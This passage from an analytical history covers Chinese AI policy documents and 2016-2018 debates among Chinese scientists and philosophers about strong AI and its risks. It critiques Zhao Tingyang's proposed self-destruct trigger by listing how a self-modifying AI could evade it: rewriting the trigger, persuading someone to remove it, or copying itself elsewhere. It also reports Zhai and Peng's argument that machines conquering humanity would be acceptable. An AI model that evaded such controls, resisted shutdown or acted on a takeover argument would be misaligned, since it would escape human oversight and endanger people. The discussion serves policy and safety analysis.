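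Under the last instruction in the 2017 plan, officials were to use old and new media to publicise progress in AI and make its healthy development "a consensus in all of society". They were also to guide public opinion promptly, to cope better with social, ethical and legal challenges. Public unease was therefore partly something for the authorities to manage. The instruction fits the cheerful coverage of AI in these years, but it cannot have caused the reassuring articles about AlphaGo, which appeared in 2016, before the plan.

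### The white paper's argument about safety

The China Electronics Standardization Institute, a think tank under the industry ministry, compiled the white paper, *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）* (2018), under the guidance of the national standards administration. DigiChina credits more than 30 organisations, but the Chinese text lists 30. About two-thirds of them are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, the facial-recognition firm SenseTime and the Chinese subsidiaries of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. The others include Peking University and Tsinghua University.

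Section 3.3, on safety, ethics and privacy, takes up only three or four pages of more than seventy. It begins with the fact that AI systems act by themselves. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the section, a system, once started, needs no further instructions to make decisions, and those decisions may have consequences that people did not foresee. Even the system's designers and manufacturers may be unable to predict its risks.

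AI is also hard to contain. A skilled person can make an AI product anywhere with a computer and an internet connection, whereas nuclear technology needs large and costly facilities. Outsiders cannot track how the program runs, and it is difficult to control how far or how fast it spreads. The white paper concluded that traditional methods of control would not work, so regulators would have to consider deeper ethical questions. Because an AI system's goals depend on its initial settings, its designers must choose goals that agree with the interests and ethics of most humans, so that it makes relatively safe decisions even when its circumstances change.

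This reasoning has a gap, because regulators who cannot find the people who make AI will struggle to make them follow ethical standards. The point about cost is also out of date. Developers of the strongest models now need enormous data centres, although a model can still spread cheaply once released.

The conclusion about design goals is close to what researchers call AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and values people want. It also recalls Bostrom's point that people must get a machine's goals right in advance. But the white paper cites neither Bostrom nor any alignment researcher for it, and there is no known evidence that the idea was borrowed. Anyone who thinks carefully about automatic machines could reach it. The white paper also omits most of what makes alignment difficult, including the possibility that designers might express a good intention badly, that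 a system might learn a different goal from the one they meant, or that it might resist correction. It gives no method for discovering what "most humans" want and does not mention what would happen to everyone else.

The 2018 white paper's safety argument applies to machines well short of strong AI, which the paper elsewhere ties to self-awareness. It therefore avoids a mistake common in the debates of 2015, when sceptics treated machines without consciousness as harmless. The white paper also reports a view, which it attributes to American private-sector experts and the US National Science and Technology Council, that strong AI was at least decades away.

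### Human interests, liability and privacy

One of the white paper's two main ethical principles, the principle of human interests, holds that the ultimate goal of AI should be human welfare. The white paper connects this goal with respect for human rights, benefits to the natural environment and fewer harmful effects on society. Its example is a university that uses machine learning to assess applicants. If the university's past admissions were biased against women, a program that learns from those records may repeat the bias or even worsen it. The program's decisions then become part of the records, and the cycle continues until somebody corrects it. Unlike stories about robot rebellions, this example shows that AI can cause harm even when nobody intends it or loses control of the machine.

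Under the principle of liability, people harmed by AI should be able to find out who is responsible and obtain compensation. This requires transparency from developers. People should know where the data came from and how and why a system made a decision, including why a neural network gave a particular output, which remains difficult today. Developers should also watch for dangers that arise when several AI systems work together. Companies that use AI should keep the necessary records and accept supervision of their algorithms, but they may protect their core parameters as trade secrets.

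The 2018 white paper admitted that practice fell well short of this. It said that engineers and design teams tended to ignore ethical issues, and that AI companies had not balanced secrecy against transparency. The admission is notable because many AI companies contributed to the document.

The 2018 white paper argued that consent was no longer enough, because AI can infer things that people never agreed to reveal, sometimes about their friends and relatives as well. It called for the law to regulate the use of data directly. It also said that AI made it easier for the government to collect citizens' data. This could improve public services, but the risk that departments and individual officials might use the data improperly deserved "sufficient attention". The State Council's 2017 plan included no such warning. The white paper did not propose a court, regulator or penalty to restrain officials.

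### How far the language spread by the end of 2018

In December 2017 the industry ministry issued a three-year action plan to carry out the State Council's plan. The ministry promised research on laws and policies, but its plan, unlike the white paper, did not mention ethics. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the action plan is full of numerical targets. By 2020, for example, facial-recognition systems were to detect more than 97 per cent of faces in complex moving scenes. *Anquan* appears often, mostly meaning cybersecurity or product reliability. The ministry also wanted a platform for testing AI, sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies.

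National legislators heard a broader account in late 2018 from Tan Tieniu (谭铁牛), a specialist in computer vision and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan (2018) described an "angel camp", which expected AI to benefit humanity, and a "devil camp", which considered it more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He told the legislators about a report by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and others on the malicious use of AI. He also warned that AI might bring a loss of control over *anquan* (translated here as "security"), weaken moral standards and erode privacy, and he asked whether AI systems should qualify as legal subjects.

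Tan considered it a misconception that robots would rule the world within 30 years, and wanted scientists to relieve the public's "panic". But he thought the move from specialised to general AI was inevitable. His main complaint was that China was "relatively lagging" in AI law and risk management, while foreign researchers had already signed the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for beneficial AI. He argued for regulation partly because he thought this lag might hold back the development of AI in China.

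Xi Jinping, China's leader, repeated the State Council's phrase on 31 October 2018, when he presided over a Politburo study session on AI. He asked officials to assess and prevent AI's potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Company leaders had already adopted similar language. In May Robin Li of Baidu had proposed four ethical principles for AI, the highest of which was that it should be *anquan* and controllable. In September Pony Ma of Tencent had asked for AI that people could understand, control, use and rely on. Outsiders had no means of enforcing the executives' statements.

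### Development, influence or real concern?

All this can be read as industrial policy with some ethics attached. The State Council put its ethical measures under a heading about laws and norms that "promote the development of AI". The white paper argued that AI could develop only if the public trusted it. Its preface, in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, urged China to "seize the commanding heights of standards innovation" while every country was still near the starting line. A country whose companies help write international standards can steer them towards its own products, and the white paper openly called for China to have a stronger international voice. DigiChina's editors grouped it with other Chinese efforts to influence AI policy around the world.

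The drafters' priorities support this reading. They listed 31 standards as urgently needed in China. Eight concern voice interaction, including one for assessing smart speakers. Only one is listed under *anquan*, and it covers "situational awareness", a cybersecurity term for keeping track of threats. None is listed under ethics, although the drafters acknowledged elsewhere that few standards yet dealt with the safety of AI itself.

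But a wish for influence does not explain everything in section 3.3. To win votes on a standards committee, the drafters did not need to mention officials who misuse personal data, and companies had little to gain from admitting that their engineers ignored ethics. Some of those involved were probably worried about these problems, but their concern had little effect on what the government planned to do first. Its numerical targets and urgent standards are better evidence of its priorities than general principles are.

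The implementation office for the 2017 plan set up an expert committee on AI governance, which announced eight national principles on 17 June 2019: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusiveness and sharing, respect for privacy, *anquan* and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Under the first, AI should conform to human values and ethics, and developers and users should avoid misusing it and must not abuse it or use it maliciously.

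## What did Chinese scientists and philosophers dispute about strong AI from 2016 to 2018?

Scientists and philosophers were already arguing about what would happen if machines could outthink people, a question the State Council's 2017 plan left open. Some doubted that anyone could build strong AI. Others thought it possible but disagreed about whether anyone should try. A July 2017 article in *Science & Technology Review* described two opposing views on whether AI threatened humanity. It also reported that Kai-Fu Lee, in a new column in The New York Times, had called AI's effects on the world economy and the global balance of power its biggest threat.

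### Could anyone build it?

Several Chinese companies treated general AI as a practical goal. *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* (Tse, 2019) collected their executives' statements for a conference on general AI. Yao Xing of Tencent named general AI as one of three strategic directions for the company's AI laboratory and called games the most important path towards it. Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com gave no date but said seven major technical problems remained. Huang Tiejun, who had written about a "superbrain" in 2015, expected success in 15 to 30 years. Companies had commercial reasons to sound ambitious, so their statements are better evidence of what they wanted than of what was feasible.

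According to 活动家's *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017), a panel that included Huang debated at a Beijing conference that May whether deep learning on large amounts of data could lead to general AI or researchers needed another method.

In a long 2017 essay, Song-Chun Zhu (朱松纯), a computer-vision researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, complained about what he called "entertainment AI". He wrote that journalists kept asking a physicist who had worked on black holes in the 1970s, and had never studied AI, to predict the end of humanity. He evidently meant Stephen Hawking. That spring, the science site 知识分子 had published Hawking's video talk to a Beijing conference, in which Hawking said powerful AI would be "either the best thing, or the worst, ever to happen to humanity". Zhu had also heard two radio presenters say that a pair of computers at Facebook had invented a language and were turning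 into a superintelligence within seconds, until a terrified programmer unplugged them. He compared such stories to a game of Chinese whispers in which people end up frightening themselves.

Zhu thought strong AI was possible. His favourite example was a wild crow in Japan that dropped nuts on a road for cars to crack, then learned to do it at a pedestrian crossing and wait for the lights to change. Nobody had trained it on millions of labelled examples, and its brain used only 0.1 to 0.2 watts. Zhu took the crow as proof that a solution existed, although scientists did not know how to reach it. His impatience with warnings is odd given this view. If general intelligence can run on so little power and learn from so little data, a machine that had it might be cheap to build and hard to contain.

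Wei Hui (危辉), a computer scientist at Fudan University, made a similar case against the hype on 8 July 2017 at a public forum held by Wenhui Bao (文汇报, 2017), which printed his lecture. He said a computer could easily solve a pair of equations but would fail if given the same problem as an old riddle about a cage of chickens and rabbits with 10 heads and 30 legs. A neural network could learn to predict one column of numbers from another without discovering that Pythagoras's theorem connected them. Wei thought copying the brain was the best hope, and he predicted that deep learning would fail within a few years if people treated it as a step towards that. The cortex has six layers, he said, while some artificial networks have more than a hundred. He was right that such networks only weakly resemble the brain, but engineers turned out not to need a closer resemblance to build general-purpose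 models, which now solve such riddles from the words alone and also prove theorems.

Zhai Zhenming and Peng Xiaoyun, philosophers at Sun Yat-sen University, argued in *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How Will 'Strong AI' Change the World?", 2016) that AlphaGo was only a tool, however well it learned. It might pass the Turing test, but passing would not show whether it had intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about something, or qualia, the felt quality of experience. They believed that machines would remain tools until their makers drew on quantum mechanics, which the two philosophers thought might explain consciousness. Until then, they wrote, a machine could get out of control only in the way that an aircraft, a dam or a nuclear plant can. They cite the Chinese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* six times in their notes, so at least some Chinese philosophers were reading it by 2016.

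Yu Hai (于海), a Fudan sociologist at the Wenhui Bao forum, also based his argument on consciousness. An engineer asked him about a prediction by the Israeli historian Yuval Harari, who had spoken in Beijing two days earlier, that inorganic beings would gradually replace organic ones. Yu agreed with Harari that existing machines had intelligence without consciousness. But he thought the prediction tacitly assumed that machines would become conscious, and that it failed completely if they did not. He said a machine might learn what people like, but it could not understand why they love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*, or what they believe in. He thought algorithms might manage the majority, whose habits are mostly routine, but could never manage the few creative people who write the laws that algorithms follow.

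Yu's distinction is sound, but his conclusion does not follow from it. Smallpox killed people without understanding them, and a capable machine could displace them in the same way. Yu also argued that future humans would refuse to give machines a "heart" because their own survival would be at stake. One of the other speakers had good reasons to doubt that humans would show such restraint.

### Should anyone try?

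Zhou Zhihua (周志华), a leading machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, opposed research on strong AI. In 2018 he published "On Strong AI" (关于强人工智能) in the magazine of the China Computer Federation, where William Wang had attacked singularity theory as junk science three years earlier. Tse quotes Zhou, without naming the source, as writing that the day strong AI appears will probably be when humanity "faces the greatest survival crisis", and that serious researchers who really believe their efforts will produce results "should not touch strong AI".

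Zhou's advice applies only to people who expect to succeed, and it does not predict that anyone will. Since a researcher who expects to fail has little reason to begin, the advice leaves almost nobody with a good reason to work on strong AI. It also undercuts Zhu's complaint, because Zhou was not an outsider. But the advice relies on each researcher's conscience. It would not stop a company that made general AI a strategic goal, or a team that reached it by gradually improving ordinary products.

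Speakers at the Wenhui Bao forum argued about whether to restrain AI research. The headline on the newspaper's transcript called for both a sprint towards original research and an ethical "brake". Jiang Xiaoyuan, who had warned about AI in the same newspaper in 2015, wanted society to stop some technologies at the source. He compared AI to a tiger cub whose owners tell themselves it is still too small to eat anyone. Lin Longnian (林龙年), a brain scientist at East China Normal University, replied that American and British scientists would carry on regardless, and that a country that stopped would fall behind and be beaten, as China had been a century earlier. When Yu said that human extinction would violate the highest principle of all, Lin gave humans and machines each a 50 per cent chance of wiping out the other. Jiang asked why anyone would then want to build the machines.

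Jiang, the forum's strongest critic of AI, still conceded the main point, that if China did not do the work, others would. He recalled that Einstein had urged the United States to build an atomic bomb and later signed a declaration against nuclear weapons. He counted AI among the controversial technologies that a country has no choice but to develop for now. He said that if China developed military AI, it should do so in the spirit in which it had built its own atomic bomb. He had no proposal for stopping a race between countries.

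Jiang also pressed Wei on why engineers go ahead when they can see the dangers. Wei answered that engineers still understood the harms poorly and would keep pushing the technology forward. He gave the example of a driverless car that has trouble recognising traffic lights. An engineer could give every junction an internet address where the car looks up the colour of the light. A hacker who broke into the site could then cause crashes, but the engineer would want to try the idea anyway because nobody had done it before.

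Wei did propose that researchers might have to restrict their work once their imitation of the brain reached consciousness, just as laws restrict cloning. This limit would be hard to apply. Wei told the audience that consciousness is an effect of the whole brain that scientific analysis might be unable to explain, so engineers might not know when they had reached it. Lin disagreed with the limit. He expected conscious robots to become a major area of research and every country to spend heavily on them.

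Zhai and Peng went further and welcomed strong AI. They argued that such a machine, if it ever existed, would have a mind of its own and a personality equal to a human being's, and would deserve the same rights and respect. Like parents, people would have created new subjects without designing their individual characters, so the new beings would be humanity's descendants and their rise would be a new stage of human evolution. Even if they rebelled and conquered the older humans, Zhai and Peng wrote, this would resemble earlier conquests in history and would not be the end of humanity.

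This is little comfort to anyone alive at the time of the conquest. The argument also holds only if the machines are conscious, since an unconscious system that displaced humanity would leave it without descendants in Zhai and Peng's sense. And developers do shape the character of their systems through training, so the comparison with parents is weaker than it looked in 2016.

### Zhao Tingyang's worries

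Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made the most ambitious Chinese attempt to say what would make superintelligence acceptable. In 2018, Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford graduate student who translated Chinese writing on AI, devoted an issue of his newsletter to Zhao's long essay. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding explains that Zhao separated near-term risks from long-term ones.

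Zhao had four near-term worries. One was a paradox of the self-driving car, which he distinguished from the trolley problem, where a bystander must decide whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. The bystander makes a single choice on the spot, while a carmaker has to decide in advance for every car it sells, and customers may refuse a car that would sacrifice its passengers. Zhao also worried about unemployment, and argued that Karl Marx had failed to foresee high technology. Marx expected workers to gain power because industry needed them, but they would lose that power if machines could replace them.

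His other near-term worries were AI weapons and the alienation of people from one another, dangers that also do not require superintelligence. Yu Hai had touched on alienation at the Wenhui Bao forum when he mentioned people who wanted to marry only a robot.

Zhao worried about superintelligence itself for a different reason. He accepted that it might be some way off, but Tse quotes him as saying that people should "prepare for a rainy day", because AI might bring "the irreversible end of humanity". He developed the point in a 2022 book, which Xuejian Zhou reviewed in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*. In the book, Zhao argues that existing AI is still a Turing machine, which follows its program and cannot reflect on itself, but that a "super Turing machine" with free will could change both its own program and the rules of society to suit its needs. Humans would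 then no longer decide how the world works, and their existence would be at risk.

Ding asks in a headline whether Zhao is China's Bostrom. Both men treat superintelligence as a threat to human existence and worry about machines that redesign themselves. But unlike Bostrom, Zhao makes self-consciousness part of the definition of super AI in the 2022 book and considers it the source of the danger. Zhao therefore gives less warning about a system that is very capable but not self-conscious.

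### Zhao's three safety conditions

In the 2018 essay, Zhao proposed boundless energy, for example from extremely efficient solar power, so that humans and superintelligence would not have to compete for it. This addresses a real part of the problem, the competition for resources that Bostrom also expected. But a machine with an open-ended goal could use all the energy it received and still build more solar collectors, which take up land and metal that people also need. People who can switch the machine off would also remain an obstacle to its goal, however much energy it had. Finally, superintelligence might arrive long before boundless energy does, and might even be what makes such energy possible.

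Zhao's technical condition was a kind of bomb inside the AI, which would destroy the system if it tried to modify its own programming. If the trigger were part of the software, however, a machine able to rewrite itself could start by rewriting the trigger. Engineers could put the trigger in separate hardware that the program cannot alter, but the machine might still persuade someone to remove it, or copy itself to a computer that has none. It could also avoid setting off the trigger by leaving its own program unchanged and writing a better one.

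Zhao's later ideas strengthen the objection. According to Xuejian Zhou, Zhao keeps the self-destruct mechanism in the 2022 book but also suggests that an AI could invent its own universal language, equivalent to human language, and use it to reinterpret and rebuild every system of programs. Such an AI could presumably reinterpret the instruction to destroy itself.

The best argument for the device is that it only has to work when the system first tries to improve itself, while it is still only as capable as its makers have made it, rather than contain a superintelligence forever. That would be the right time to intervene, but engineers would have to define what counts as modification. AlphaGo improved by adjusting its own networks, and a strict trigger would destroy any system that learned this way. A looser trigger would have to distinguish harmless learning from dangerous redesign, which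 nobody knows how to do reliably. A developer in a hurry would also be tempted to leave the device out.

That temptation is one reason for Zhao's political condition, a world order he calls Tianxia (天下), "all under heaven". Tianxia has no outsiders and is meant to secure peace and the shared interests of people from many cultures, whereas the present system leaves each state to pursue its own interests. In the 2022 book, Zhao argues that only such an order could control capital and power and manage the risks of technology for the whole world. Its global authority could forbid any activity that was too dangerous.

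Tianxia would answer Lin's objection at the forum, because nobody would be left outside the system to carry on the research. It is also the hardest of the three conditions to meet, because states that cannot agree on much smaller matters would have to accept a common authority before the technology arrived. The authority would need inspectors who could find a hidden project anywhere, and if it misused its power, there would be no rival state to resist it or offer refuge. A treaty limited to the most dangerous kinds of AI research would be easier to reach and would still address the race that worried Jiang and Lin, though states could refuse to join. In his slides, Tse listed Tianxia only among ideas for further research and put more weight on joint technical work and shared principles.

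### How to read what they said in public

Ding used Zhao's essay to dismiss the "fiction" that nobody in China was discussing AI ethics. One serious essay is enough to refute that claim, and Zhao was not alone. In *The Fourth Revolution*, Zhang and Zhang (2018), two scholars at Tsinghua University, looked for the foundations of AI ethics in Luciano Floridi's philosophy of information. They concluded that AI rules should rest on a new idea of who counts as a moral subject, and that responsibility should come first in practice. But a handful of works cannot show how common the concern was. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed him the essay, although a professor of political philosophy told him that Zhao was very influential in China. Foreigners who believed that there was no debate may not have come across it.

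Politics also affected what scholars could say. Logogram warns that experts in China generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party and sometimes repeat a message when told to. But they have considerable freedom where leaders have not settled on a policy, and the subjects they choose give some idea of what they think. Strong AI was such a case between 2016 and 2018. Jiang told the Wenhui Bao forum that local governments should not encourage factories to replace workers with robots merely to cut costs, and Zhou Zhihua advised colleagues to leave strong AI alone. Both remarks were inconvenient while the government was promoting robots and AI, which is a reason to think that both men meant them.

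The limits are easier to see in what the speakers left out. Wei listed the loss of privacy among the risks of AI but didn't mention the state. At the same forum he praised Chinese work on large-scale video surveillance, citing the face-recognition system at the 2010 Shanghai Expo, which compared nearly a million faces a day. He may have seen nothing wrong with the system, or he may have thought it unwise to object in a Shanghai newspaper. Zhao's position is also hard to interpret. Although Tianxia sounds radical as a plan for world government, he could recommend it without offending anyone in power. It is close enough to Xi Jinping's slogan of a "community of shared future for mankind" that Tse listed the two side by side.

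Logogram thinks it plausible that some Chinese scientists comment on AI safety largely to place themselves in a global class of farsighted thinkers, especially those who came to the subject recently and have little of substance to say. It thinks they are much less likely to be trying to deceive foreigners, since they mostly speak in Chinese to Chinese audiences. This fits the Wenhui Bao forum, where speakers contradicted one another in front of about 300 people. Tse's slides call for more caution because he was arguing for cooperation with China at a conference on beneficial AI, and so had reason to choose quotations that would encourage his listeners. His selection shows that prominent people said such things, but not how many of their colleagues agreed.

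A 2016 survey asked AI experts in many countries when machines would exceed human performance, and Tse gives the Chinese median as 28 years. The nearest evidence of Chinese opinion on whether anyone should build strong AI is from 2021. For *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun surveyed people in China between 18 May and 14 July of that year and received 1,032 valid responses. They defined strong AI as AI that equals or surpasses humans at everything, which left consciousness out of the question. More than three-quarters of the participants who worked in AI thought it achievable. Of all participants, 77 per cent thought people should develop it, and 68 per cent thought it would pose an existential risk to humanity. At least 45 per cent must therefore have held both views, unless many participants skipped one of the questions.

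Scholars in the humanities and social sciences were the least keen, but 64 per cent were still in favour. Only about 55 of them took part, and the researchers distributed the survey partly through their own WeChat contacts, so the figures do not represent Chinese scholars in general. Among participants with high academic honours, mostly from China's computing and AI societies, 72 per cent saw an existential risk. This was slightly higher than the share among the rest, but in a group of about 60 the difference is two or three people.

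Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* cites a survey from Zeng's research centre as evidence that most experts took a negative view of developing large language models. If this is Zeng and Sun's survey, the claim is mistaken. More than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, and most of the experts who answered favoured developing it.
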